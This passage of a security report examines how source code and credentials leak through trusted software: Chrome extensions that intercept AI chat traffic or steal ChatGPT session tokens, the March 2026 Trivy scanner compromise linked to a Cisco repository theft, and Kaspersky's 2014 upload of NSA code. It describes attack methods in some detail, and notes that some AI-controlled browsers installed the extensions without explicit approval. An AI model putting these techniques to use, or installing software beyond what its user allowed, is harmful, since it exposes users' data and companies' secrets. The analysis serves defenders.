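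Cyberhaven gives the share of such machines as 0.0002 per cent, or one in 500,000. When the news broke, SiliconANGLE reported that the hijacked extensions had more than 400,000 users, and 0.0002 per cent of about 400,000 is less than one machine. Cyberhaven may have written a fraction as a percentage, in which case the true figure would be 0.02 per cent.

### What the extension could have taken from a code-hosting site

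Cyberhaven's reports don't list the permissions its extension held. But an extension that monitors company data moving between websites needs to work on many sites, and code-hosting sites such as GitHub are obvious ones to include.

If the attacker had targeted GitHub instead of Facebook, the malicious code, like any script inserted into a signed-in page, could have read the files, proposed changes and private discussions that an engineer opened, and requested others in the engineer's name. GitHub lets users download a whole repository as a single compressed file, so the code wouldn't have needed to copy it page by page.

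If the extension could also read cookies, which requires a separate permission in Chrome, the attacker could have copied the engineer's session and continued from another computer. Some companies accept connections to their repositories only from their own network. This would stop an attacker from using a copied session outside that network, but it would not block requests from the engineer's own browser.

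The attacker would probably have had to rewrite part of the code first, since much of it relied on Facebook's own systems. That would have been little work compared with getting control of the extension. Cyberhaven's customers were companies with data worth protecting, but the attacker apparently used this access to look for advertising accounts.

### How code reaches an AI chat

Extensions can also get code from conversations with AI assistants. An engineer who wants to know why a function is slow may paste it into ChatGPT, along with the database query it runs and the table layout. The assistant replies with a corrected version and an explanation. Over several months, one engineer's chats can include much of the code that gave the team trouble.

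Encryption protects these messages between the browser and the AI company's server, but the browser has to decrypt them for display. A script that an extension inserts into the page can then read them without needing a password or exploiting a flaw in ChatGPT.

Chrome normally keeps such a script separate from the page's own code, as Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher explain in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), so the script can read the displayed text but can't change the code behind it. An extension's script can instead be set to run in the page's own environment. There it can replace the page's function for sending requests with one that copies each message before passing it on. This captures the conversation directly, even if the site changes its layout.

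A company can't prevent this copying through its contract with an AI provider. The contract may forbid the provider from keeping the chats or training on them, but the extension copies messages in the browser before the provider receives them.

### Two imitations of a legitimate sidebar

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that copied chats this way. "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI" had more than 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more" had more than 300,000. Both imitated a genuine extension from the company AITOPIA and provided the same feature, a panel for chatting with AI models on any web page.

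After installation, the extensions asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, the extensions recorded the address of every page the user visited. When an address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek", they also read the user's messages and the assistant's replies from the page. They stored this data on the user's computer and sent it to the operators' server every 30 minutes.

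The page addresses alone could help someone who wanted a company's code. An address on GitHub usually includes the names of the organisation, the repository and the file. The addresses of internal sites reveal which systems a company uses, and some addresses contain tokens that let the holder sign in.

Microsoft's own analysis of the two extensions, published in March 2026, found that their updates turned data collection back on for users who had declined it. Microsoft also saw some AI-controlled browsers, which carry out tasks for the user, install the extensions without asking for explicit approval.

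OX Security says the extensions copied complete conversations, but Microsoft's technical analysis describes excerpts. The researchers may have examined different versions of the extensions. An excerpt could still contain a whole function or a password, so the difference matters less for an engineer's chats than it might for longer documents.

Microsoft found signs of the extensions in more than 20,000 organisations that use its security products. That figure is better evidence of their reach into companies than the download count, but it doesn't show how many employees discussed code while an extension was running. Neither OX Security nor Microsoft names a company that lost code.

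OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and Google replied by the next day that it was reviewing them. Both were still available when The Hacker News covered the case, though one had lost its "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions that follow its recommended practices. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that both were no longer in the store. Users who uninstalled one of them were shown the other in a new tab, so some may have installed it as a replacement.

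Expel's *On the radar* reports that the security firm handled several dozen incidents in one month in which Chrome extensions copied AI conversations. In June 2026 researchers found two supposed ad blockers, with almost 90,000 users between them, that recorded chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*.

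### Sixteen extensions that targeted ChatGPT sessions

An attacker who steals a session token doesn't have to wait for the user to open a chat. *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions Built to Steal* (Zagarov, 2026) describes extensions that claimed to improve ChatGPT, 15 in Chrome's store and one in Microsoft Edge's. They shared code and a server, and several were published or updated on the same dates, so LayerX, the security firm that found them, thinks the same people made them all.

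In all but one of the variants LayerX analysed, a script ran in ChatGPT's own page environment and replaced the function that sends requests. When ChatGPT sent a request containing the token that identified the user's session, the script copied the token, and a second script sent it to the operators' server.

According to Zagarov, the operators could use the token to open the user's whole chat history and reach services the user had connected to ChatGPT, such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. A copied chat contains only the code that the engineer pasted, but a GitHub connection might expose repositories the engineer had never discussed with ChatGPT. The intruder's access would depend on what the user had allowed ChatGPT to read, and asking ChatGPT for files would be slower than downloading a repository directly.

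LayerX shows that the extensions sent the tokens out, but not that anyone used them. Together the extensions had only about 900 downloads, roughly a thousandth as many as the two sidebar extensions. LayerX, which sells protection against such extensions, says it published early to stop them before they spread. All 16 were still available when it published, and one had a "Featured" badge.

Uninstalling an extension doesn't invalidate a token it has stolen, so the user would also have to end the active ChatGPT sessions. If the extension only copied chats, there is no stolen session to revoke, and the user can't get the copies back.

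### Established products that collected chats

Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promises privacy by hiding the user's internet address, had more than 6 million users in Chrome's store. Koi Security found that it copied conversations on ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by intercepting the traffic inside their pages. It did this even when the VPN was off. Seven other listings from the same publisher contained the same code, bringing the total to more than 8 million users.

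Many of these people installed the product before it had the feature. An automatic update added it on 9 July 2025, switched on by default and with no setting to turn it off. Unlike Cyberhaven's attacker, the publisher was entitled to release updates, so checking who published this one would not have caught the change.

Urban VPN disclosed some of the collection. Its consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented this as a way to protect the user. Its privacy policy said it collected prompts and replies and disclosed prompts for marketing analytics. But the store listing said the publisher didn't sell user data to third parties outside approved uses, and people who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this technically disclosed but far outside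 what users expected.

Koi also says that the publisher sold the conversations to advertisers. The policy passages it quotes describe sharing browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, which turned it into commercial "insights" for its business partners. They don't make clear whether the partners received the text of chats or only statistics drawn from them. If a company's engineers had pasted code into the chats, its exposure to the publisher and BiScience would be a leak even if the partners received only statistics.

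Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, has been more explicit about what it collects. According to The Hacker News, its extension, with about a million users, could monitor AI conversations from May 2025. A privacy policy dated 30 December 2025 lists prompts, replies and uploaded files among the data it may collect. Two days later an update added a pop-up showing the full terms for users to accept, but by then the extension had been able to collect chats for more than seven months.

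Similarweb says it takes steps, where possible, to remove details that identify people. This does little to protect trade secrets, because a function is still valuable to a competitor without the engineer's name on it.

Secure Annex, a firm that studies extensions, also accused StayFocusd, a tool for limiting time on distracting websites, of collecting chats. In *Are extensions allowed to exfiltrate AI chats, unrelated to their core function?*, a message to Google's forum for extension developers, Arnott (2026) reports seeing Similarweb, Poper Blocker, WhatRuns and Stylish send chats out. He could show only that StayFocusd was able to, since he had to substitute his own server for the real one to make it do so.

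Poper Blocker began collecting AI chats about 24 hours after installation, when its server sent new settings. A reviewer who tested it for an hour would have seen nothing wrong. Chrome's current rules ban extensions from running code downloaded from a server, but these settings only switched on code that was already in the extension. The attacker who hijacked Cyberhaven's extension similarly used downloaded settings to choose a target.

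### How many AI-themed extensions are malicious

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to find out how common such extensions are. They collected 5,551 extensions that appeared in Chrome's store between 1 January and 15 September 2025 and had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They looked for warning signs in each extension's code, network traffic and publisher history, and people then reviewed the suspicious ones.

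This process found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, about 2.8 per cent of the sample. The team added 187 from earlier public reports, for a total of 341. Only 29 of these posed as generative AI tools, such as chatbots and writing assistants.

The paper's text counts all 29 of those extensions among the 154 new discoveries, but its list contains 30, with 18 attributed to earlier reports. By that list, the team found only 12 new malicious extensions posing as generative AI tools. The others found in the search, including one that offered Pokémon-themed cursors, had AI-related words in their listings but belonged to different categories.

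The 2.8 per cent is also a poor measure of code theft, because some of the malicious extensions made money by sending users to pages that earned the operators a commission, or by leading them to install unwanted programs. The researchers connected their examples to two campaigns of this kind, one with at least 68 extensions and the other with at least 75. They don't give the number of extensions that copied AI chats. The share could also be too low, because it leaves out malicious extensions that others had already reported and any that didn't show the warning signs.

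One extension described in the paper, "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", had about 350 installs and worked as advertised, passing questions to the real DeepSeek service. Its first two versions were harmless, but a later update added a connection to a malicious server. The update also scrambled the 8,000-line background program again, which made it hard for a reviewer to see what had changed.

"Perplexity Search" changed the browser's search settings so that a question typed into the address bar went first to the operator's server, which recorded it and forwarded the user to Perplexity, a genuine AI search service. The extension didn't read web pages, and engineers seldom type long pieces of code into an address bar, so this method threatens code less than access to chat pages does.

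"Supersonic AI", an email assistant with 26 users, is a less clear case. The researchers watched it send the text of an email, including a LinkedIn verification code, to its server as soon as the user opened the message. They classify this as theft, but the extension advertised automatic summaries, and an honest product that summarised email on a server would also have to send the text there. The paper doesn't show whether anyone misused the email or what the publisher had told users.

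### Google's response

Google has acted against both hijacked publishing accounts and excessive data collection. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that since May 2025 publishers can have the store reject any new version that isn't signed with their own private key. This would probably have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, because the attacker could upload extensions but, according to the company, hadn't compromised its signing keys. The protection is optional, and it fails if a publisher keeps the private key where an attacker can steal it.

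It has no effect on publishers who copy chats themselves. Google's *Program Policies* already allowed extensions to collect browsing activity only for a feature described prominently on the store page and in the product. Koi also notes that they banned transferring user data to data brokers. Urban VPN's collection therefore appears to have broken existing rules for months while the extension had a "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after a review.

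Google announced stricter rules for Chrome extensions on 1 July (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). An extension may now collect only the data it strictly needs for its stated purpose, and it must prominently disclose all collection. Publishers must also tell users if an extension changes how it handles their data after installation. Google began enforcing the rules on 1 August.

As written, these rules would prohibit an ad blocker from collecting chats even if its privacy policy disclosed the collection. Similarweb's case is harder to judge, because the company says it needs the data to provide its traffic statistics. Google would have to decide whether showing a user those statistics strictly requires copying that user's conversations.

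Google's record of enforcing its earlier rules is mixed. Arnott wrote in June that Google had removed Urban VPN from the store, but that his own reports about other extensions had led to no action or only to the loss of a badge. His message includes no reply from Google and predates the new rules.

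## The compromised Trivy scanner and Cisco's source code

In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a free program from the company Aqua Security that, like Cyberhaven's hijacked extension, is a security product. Trivy checks code, cloud settings and container images (packaged copies of software, ready to run) for known flaws, and many companies run it automatically whenever an engineer changes their code. For several hours on 19 March, it stole credentials from the machines that ran it. On 31 March the news site BleepingComputer reported that attackers had used credentials stolen this way to copy more than 300 of Cisco's private repositories.

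### How the attackers kept their access

The attack on Trivy began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated jobs on GitHub Actions and obtained a powerful access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). StepSecurity dates the break-in to 28 February and says it ended in a full takeover of Trivy's repository.

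Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials. This took a few days, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory that Trivy's own team appears to have written. According to the advisory, an attacker may have used an old token that still worked during those days to read the new secrets as the team put them in place. Aqua says only that some of the credentials the attackers held were still valid. Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

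Trivy's team could therefore have replaced every credential on its list and still failed, if the attackers were copying the replacements. The safe order is to revoke all the old credentials before issuing any new ones, but that can temporarily halt a project's automated releases.

### How existing versions became malicious

The attackers returned at about 17:43 on 19 March (all times are UTC). Engineers can get Trivy as a program or as an action, a ready-made step that they add to their jobs on GitHub Actions. Each version of an action has a tag, a label that points to one commit in the action's repository. Anyone with enough control over the repository can move the tag to another commit.

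The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main Trivy action to commits that contained malware, along with all seven tags on setup-trivy, an action that installs the program. A company that had used the same version for two years therefore received the malicious code at its next build without updating anything.

A release-age delay would probably not have helped, because the version numbers were old. The attackers had copied the original author, date and description onto each altered commit. Aqua later found that the forged commits lacked the GitHub signature on the genuine ones, and that a forged commit dated 2021 could have a parent commit from March 2026. Few engineers would check for either sign before running a scan.

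Aqua and GitHub's advisory both recommend referring to an action by the full hash of a commit, which nobody can redirect. This didn't protect every company that did it, because before 9 April 2025 the main action fetched setup-trivy by a movable tag. A company that had pinned the main action to an older commit ran a genuine action that could then download a malicious one.

It is less clear why version 0.35.0 of the main action escaped. The advisory attributes this to immutable releases, a GitHub feature that locks published versions, which Trivy's team had turned on in early March. Aqua gives the same reason in one passage, but in another it says the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers built their forgeries, so moving it would have been awkward and might have drawn attention. If that is the real reason, the escape is little evidence of how well the feature works. Aqua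 also found that GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned versions, possibly because the attackers had locked them after making the change.

The attackers also used Trivy's release system to publish a new version, 0.69.4. They made the system download altered source code from an outside address whose name resembled Aqua's, so the malicious code never appeared in the main branch of Trivy's repository, where a reviewer might have noticed it.

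Aqua says its team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38, nearly three hours after it began. But the advisory shows that the malicious program was still available until about 21:42, and the main action until about 05:40 the next morning. A company that searched its logs only up to 20:38 could miss nine hours of exposure.

On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images, where they stayed up for about ten hours. The warning in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) covers images downloaded up to 01:36 on 23 March. Docker says it removed the versions at around 08:00, so a cautious company would also check for downloads between those times.

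The same evening, the attackers made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua doesn't say what the repositories contained. It says its commercial products were unaffected because it builds them outside GitHub, with separate credentials, and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

### What the malware did on build servers

The poisoned actions ran on build servers, the machines that assemble and test a company's software. The malicious code took up about half of a 204-line script and ran before the normal scan, which still gave engineers the results they expected.

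On GitHub's temporary machines, the malware read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the jobs. When companies ran the jobs on their own machines, it searched more than 50 places for SSH keys, cloud keys, Git credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the address that resembled Aqua's.

If sending the stolen data failed and the malware had a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the data there, encrypted so that only the attackers could read it. Aqua advises companies to look for a repository named tpcp-docs, whose presence would be evidence that the theft succeeded.

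GitHub deletes its temporary machines after each job, so a company using them had no infected computer to clean, but it did have to replace the secrets. Secrets on a build server often belong to the company rather than to one engineer, and may allow whoever holds them to publish the company's software or change its live systems.

### What it did on developers' computers

Engineers who ran Trivy 0.69.4 on their own computers faced a longer-lasting threat. The program started the real scanner alongside malicious code, which collected credentials and then checked whether it was running on GitHub Actions. If it wasn't, it installed a background program that regularly contacted a server for something to download.

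At first the server returned only a link to a joke music video on YouTube, and the background program ignored YouTube links. By 22 March the attackers had replaced the link with working malware. An engineer who ran the compromised scanner on 19 March could therefore have received new malware three days later, long after Aqua had withdrawn that version. By the evening of 22 March the server's host had blocked the address. Deleting Trivy doesn't remove the background program, so Aqua tells engineers to remove it separately.

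The background program relied on systemd, which starts services on most Linux computers and doesn't exist on Windows or macOS. The attackers also published versions of 0.69.4 for those systems, where the search for credentials may still have worked. The program checked only for GitHub Actions, so it would have treated a build server on another service, such as Jenkins, as a developer's computer.

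Many engineers were never exposed because the malicious program was available for little more than three hours. The standard Trivy package in Homebrew, a popular installer for Macs, was also safe because Homebrew builds it from the project's source code. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026) lists persistent backdoors on developers' machines among the results of the attack, but neither Aqua nor the advisory gives the number of infected computers. Build servers probably account for most of the stolen credentials, because the main action was malicious for about four times as long as the program and ran without anyone having to download it.

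### Why attackers target security tools

A scanner has to read a company's code, so monitoring software is unlikely to flag it for opening every file in a project. Scanners also download lists of newly discovered flaws from their makers, so the attackers sent the stolen data to a near-copy of Aqua's address, which somebody skimming a network log could easily have mistaken for the real one.

Field Effect, a security company, points to users' trust in Trivy and to the scanner's place in automated build and deployment systems. Companies often require a scan before they release software, so engineers can't skip it. Security tools also tend to be on the allowlist already, and administrators sometimes exempt them from other security software because two such programs can interfere with each other.

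Trivy's role as a security tool may still matter less than the fact that it runs alongside credentials. The attackers were apparently TeamPCP, the group behind the later TanStack attack. The group's name appears in the malware, and Aqua considers the attribution plausible but notes that somebody could have planted the name. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an update for the security training organisation SANS, reports that Google's analysts attribute four compromises from this period to the group. Two involved scanners from Aqua and Checkmarx, and the others involved LiteLLM, an interface to AI models, and Telnyx, which sells communications services.

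A scanner also rarely needs the credentials stored where it runs. A company could scan its code in a separate job that holds no cloud keys or publishing tokens. A compromised scanner could still copy the code, but it would find few credentials for other systems. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a few of the foundation's open-source projects used the Trivy action in their builds. Their code was already public, so the main risk was theft of secrets from the build server.

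The compromise of Checkmarx followed within days. Aqua reports that researchers at Wiz found malicious code in the action for KICS, which checks the settings of cloud systems. Aqua's post calls KICS its own product, but Microsoft names Checkmarx as the maker. SOCRadar, another security company, says Checkmarx disclosed a compromise of two GitHub Actions workflows. Workflows run on build servers, so this doesn't show that anything reached an engineer's laptop. Hartman lists Open VSX among the places the campaign reached, which suggests editor extensions were involved somewhere, but he doesn't say whose.

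### The report about Cisco

BleepingComputer cited unnamed sources for its account of the theft at Cisco. According to SC Media, a source close to the matter said that attackers used a malicious GitHub Action from the Trivy compromise to get into Cisco's build and development environment and steal data and credentials from dozens of devices. The credentials included Amazon cloud keys, which the attackers used in a limited number of Cisco's accounts. The incident had already been contained.

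The copied repositories reportedly held the code for Cisco AI Assistant and AI Defense, a product that protects companies' AI systems. Mynavi News' *Trivy侵害で開発環境に侵入か Ciscoで認証情報やコード流出の可能性* (2026) adds that some of the code was for unreleased products. Neither Mynavi News nor Hartman mentions model weights.

Mynavi News had found no official announcement from Cisco by 3 April. On 8 April Hartman wrote that the company had still made no public statement specifically about the later extortion demand. He nevertheless calls Cisco the best-known technology company "confirmed" as a direct victim of the Trivy attack, based on BleepingComputer's report rather than confirmation from Cisco.

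The report is still fairly credible. A thief hoping for a ransom would have had little reason to say that the incident was over or that the attackers had reached only a few cloud accounts. The source was more likely somebody who knew about Cisco's response. The report also fits Aqua's finding that the malware collected the kinds of credentials the attackers are said to have used.

It is harder to tell how the breach spread inside Cisco. A GitHub Action runs on build servers, but Hartman says the attackers also gained access to developer workstations, and Mynavi News mentions devices in a laboratory. The attackers may have used stolen credentials to move from the build servers to other machines. Some engineers may also have run the poisoned program themselves, or some of the devices may have been build servers on Cisco's own premises. In any case, the attackers reportedly cloned the repositories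 from GitHub, as the thieves did at CrowdSec, so they didn't need to copy them from engineers' disks.

Accounts of the customers' code differ too. Hartman writes that some of the repositories belonged to banks, outsourcing companies and US government agencies. Mynavi News says only that they were connected with such organisations, and SC Media says the agencies "purportedly" owned the government repositories. A repository connected with a bank might hold only Cisco's own code for a product Cisco supplied, while one belonging to the bank might contain the bank's own programs, which would be a much more serious loss for the bank.

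### What the attackers claimed

The criminal group ShinyHunters, which steals data and demands money not to publish it, posted a threat against Cisco on 31 March, the day of BleepingComputer's report, with a deadline of 3 April. According to Hartman, the group claimed to have more than 3 million records from Salesforce, where companies keep customer information, along with additional GitHub repositories and files from Cisco's cloud storage. It said the records included details of staff at the FBI, NASA and other government bodies.

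Nobody had independently verified these claims by 8 April, and the group had published no data that Hartman could see. He suggests the criminals may have been struggling to turn stolen credentials into money, but notes that they may have been negotiating privately. The group could equally have been exaggerating, and the missed deadline is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

ShinyHunters could have had access to Cisco without carrying out the Trivy attack. The group had earlier confirmed that it had seen credentials from TeamPCP's collection, and BleepingComputer's sources reportedly said that several attackers had been active in Cisco's systems. If so, each may have copied different things.

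In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had listed Cisco among more than 2,500 organisations whose credentials TeamPCP took through LiteLLM. The group had compromised LiteLLM in March through the poisoned Trivy, then used it to steal cloud, SSH and AI service keys from the machines that installed it. The article attributes the attack to a "known vulnerability" in Trivy, which conflicts with Aqua's account of stolen credentials and with the article's own mention of a compromised build.

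The listing is some evidence that thieves held some of Cisco's credentials, but it concerns a different theft from the one BleepingComputer described and doesn't show that anyone copied code. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked nearly five months after the theft, although the organisation concerned, which TechRadar doesn't name, insisted that it had replaced them.

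## Kaspersky antivirus and the NSA's source code

In 2014 an antivirus program from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab copied secret source code from a home computer in the Baltimore area. By the company's account, the program was working as intended, whereas Trivy stole secrets only after attackers had altered it. The code appears to have belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. An NSA employee had taken it home without permission.

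The program correctly recognised some of the employee's files as malware, which the NSA writes to break into foreign computers. The program then sent Kaspersky an archive that also contained source code. The matter became public in October 2017, when American newspapers reported that Russian government hackers had obtained NSA secrets from a computer running Kaspersky's software. Kaspersky confirmed the upload but said it had deleted the archive and shared it with nobody.

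### The employee who took the files home

Nghia Hoang Pho became a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, in 2006. In a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), he admitted taking paper and digital documents home between 2010 and March 2015. Many were marked top secret, and he knew he had no right to keep them there. According to AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018), he told the court he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion before he retired. Prosecutors had agreed to recommend eight years in prison, and the judge gave him five and a half.

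The facts Pho admitted don't mention Kaspersky or Russia. The link to Kaspersky comes from an unnamed US intelligence official, who told Volz and Walcott of Reuters that Pho was the employee in the newspaper reports. Kaspersky says it can't identify the user, but it traced the computer's internet address to the Baltimore area and thought the files belonged to someone who developed the malware. Pho lived in that area and did that job, so the official was probably right. The omission from the court record is weak evidence against the link, because the agreement says its facts are incomplete.

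### How the archive reached Kaspersky

The fullest account of the upload is Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Since March 2014, the company's researchers had been studying advanced hacking tools whose makers they called the Equation Group. According to Fortune (2017), former NSA employees told Reuters in 2015 that the group was an NSA project.

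To find more of these tools, Kaspersky's analysts wrote signatures, which are patterns that antivirus software looks for in a computer's files. Some were silent test signatures, which report a match to the company without alerting the user. Several were far too broad, and one produced almost 1.5 million matches in September 2014 alone. Kaspersky calls such errors normal when analysts write signatures for rare malware. It doesn't say how many of the false matches led the software to upload a harmless file.

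On 11 September the antivirus program on the Baltimore-area computer reported what looked like Equation malware. The files' locations suggested that the user had plugged in one or more removable drives. The program detected 37 different files and uploaded them automatically. If a file was inside an archive, the program uploaded the whole archive.

One of these was a 7-Zip archive. Besides the malware, it contained four Word documents with classification markings and what appeared to be the malware's source code. Kaspersky says only the compiled programs matched its signatures. The antivirus also collected the source code and documents because it sent the archive as a single file.

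Kaspersky argues that requesting a whole archive that contains malware is standard industry practice, because it often helps security companies find the container files that criminals use to deliver malware. It also says that the user had agreed to the upload. Its shorter summary of the investigation (Kaspersky Lab, 2017) cites the software licence and the terms of the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), the cloud service that receives suspicious files from customers' computers. But Pho had no authority to consent on the NSA's behalf, even if he had read those terms.

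An analyst examined the archive, realised what it was and told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered its deletion. The company says this happened within days. It kept the malware programs, which it needed to improve detection. It now requires analysts to delete any potentially classified material they collect by accident.

### Whether the deletion protected the code

Outsiders can't check that the deletion took place. In 2017, Kaspersky's investigators found that the archive was missing from the company's sample collection, and learned by asking that the chief executive had ordered its removal. They know its contents only from the analyst's description. The report includes no record of the deletion and withholds the names and locations of the user's files to protect the user's privacy.

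Kaspersky's account of the upload is more convincing than its claim that it deleted the files, because a company accused of taking secrets had little reason to invent a story in which it received source code and classified documents. The deletion would clear the company, but it is the least supported part of its account.

Kaspersky says it found no sign that the archive had left its network, and that the only intrusion it detected there was Duqu 2.0. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, attributes Duqu 2.0 to Israeli intelligence. The Israelis broke in during 2014, and Kaspersky didn't discover them until mid-2015. They seemed particularly interested in its research on groups such as the Equation Group. They may have been able to read the archive if they got in before it was deleted.

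The files could also have leaked directly from the user's computer. The user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Kaspersky thinks the user must have turned off its antivirus to install Office. Once the antivirus was running again, it detected the backdoor on 4 October and blocked its connections. Nobody knows how long the backdoor ran before then or whether anyone used it.

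Kaspersky also counts 121 other alerts on the same computer, which it calls malware, and suggests that several outsiders could have had access. But Kaspersky labelled more than 40 of them "not-a-virus", a label it uses for software such as advertising programs and password-recovery tools. A developer of hacking tools might have kept some of the password-recovery tools for work.

### What American officials said

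The first report, in the Wall Street Journal on 5 October 2017, cited unidentified sources. The Journal said the stolen material included the computer code the NSA uses for spying, according to DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017). Volz and Menn (2017) wrote in *Russian hackers stole U.S. cyber secrets from NSA* that Reuters couldn't verify the story. The New York Times reported Israel's role on 10 October.

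According to its anonymous sources, the Israelis inside Kaspersky's network saw Russian government hackers using the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. The Israelis told the NSA that the hackers sent what they found to Russian intelligence, and supplied screenshots as evidence. The story doesn't establish whether Kaspersky helped. The hackers might have exploited the software without the company's knowledge, or Russian intelligence might have placed people inside the company. Experts also suggested to Reuters that the hackers could have intercepted files on their way to Kaspersky, though the company says its encryption should have prevented this.

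Kaspersky denies that it ever wrote signatures to find classified documents. Its investigators found a signature from 2015 that contained the words "secret" and "pass", but an analyst had written it to detect a spying program that searched for files with those words in their names. Kaspersky suggests that an intruder watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood its purpose. This might explain a screenshot showing the word "secret", but doesn't explain a search for the code names of American programs.

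Kaspersky's hunt for Equation malware could have looked even more suspicious because its software was searching customers' computers for NSA tools and sending copies back to the company. This is close to what the Israelis reportedly saw. The important difference is that the officials say the hackers then passed the files to Russian intelligence. The screenshots or other records that might show this haven't been published.

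The dates don't quite match either. The Journal put the theft in 2015, but Kaspersky thinks the newspaper's sources got the year wrong. A separate theft in 2015 is also possible, since Pho kept the material until March of that year, but Kaspersky says it found no similar incident between 2015 and 2017.

The government's statements in court don't settle the question. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, wrote to the judge that the agency had been forced to abandon important initiatives because Pho left its tools on devices connected to the internet (NSA, 2018). But Rogers also explained that the government often has to treat material as compromised once it loses control of it. The NSA would probably have had to abandon the tools even if nobody had stolen them.

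The public evidence therefore supports Kaspersky's account of how it got the archive, while the claim that Russia got it too comes only from anonymous officials. Both could be true. If Russian intelligence had access to Kaspersky's systems, it could have copied the archive before the company deleted it, without the company knowing.

### From federal ban to sales ban

On 13 September 2017, before the newspaper reports appeared, the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky's products. According to the New York Times, the decision relied largely on the Israeli intelligence. Congress then banned federal use of the products through the defence act for fiscal year 2018.

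In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to private customers. From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new sales of antivirus or other security software in the United States, and from 29 September it could not provide updates or run KSN there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), people who kept using the software would face no penalty but would do so at their own risk. International Trade Insights (2024) reports that Kaspersky responded by announcing that it would gradually close its American business.

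The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) bases its case on what Kaspersky could do, or what Russia could make it do, and its public text doesn't mention the 2014 upload. Russian law requires companies to help the security services, and antivirus software can read every file on a computer. KSN's instructions for choosing which files to collect are secret and can change daily, so Kaspersky could use them to search for sensitive data. The Bureau lists intellectual property among the things Russia could obtain.

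Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia saw only statistics and data that couldn't be traced to a person. The Bureau answered that company leaders could change the internal rules limiting this access at will. It also rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards, because the changes to its American operations and staffing would have left the business connected to Russia, and the technical measures didn't address the risk that Kaspersky could withhold updates or misuse its software's access to customers' computers.

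The Bureau's argument is sound and doesn't require proof of past theft, but most of the technical part applies to any antivirus company. The New York Times reported that the NSA itself has exploited antivirus software in its foreign operations. Kaspersky differs in which government has power over it, so a business outside the United States could reasonably ask the same questions about an American product.

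### What a company can restrict today

Security software still uploads files for analysis. By default, Microsoft Defender can send suspicious compiled programs without asking, so it would probably have sent the NSA's compiled tools. It is less clear what it would have done with an archive containing programs, source code and Word documents.

An ordinary software company could lose code in the same way. For example, an engineer might compress a project folder to move it to another computer. If one test file in the folder resembled malware, a program that uploaded whole archives would send the vendor all of the project's code. The company can reduce this risk, but each restriction makes malware harder to detect or investigate:

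| Restriction | What stays inside the company | What detection loses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off automatic samples | File contents, though details such as hashes still go to the vendor | The vendor's examination of files that nobody has seen before |
| Exclude code folders from scanning | Files in those folders | Detection of malware stored among the code |
| Turn off remote file collection by security staff | Files that an intruder in the administration portal could request | A quick way to get evidence from an infected computer |
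| Shorten the list of file types that automated investigations send | Source files, if the company removes their types | Analysis of malicious scripts of the same types |

Turning off sample uploads matters most when malware is new. If a malicious program was released 20 minutes ago, its hash probably isn't on any list, and the other details may show little except that the file is unfamiliar. If uploads are on, the vendor can examine the program and block it for all its customers. Otherwise, the security software has to rely on what it can detect by itself until somebody else sends the vendor a copy. Many of the programs that steal engineers' credentials are new when they arrive, so a company that turns off uploads to protect its code becomes somewhat more vulnerable to credential theft.

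Excluding code folders is usually worse. npm puts downloaded packages inside the project's folder, so the exclusion would also cover malicious packages like the ones from TanStack. A company with sensitive code would do better to turn off automatic sample submission only on the computers that hold that code, and have its security staff check suspicious files and submit the harmless-looking ones by hand. This is slower and needs people available when an alert arrives.

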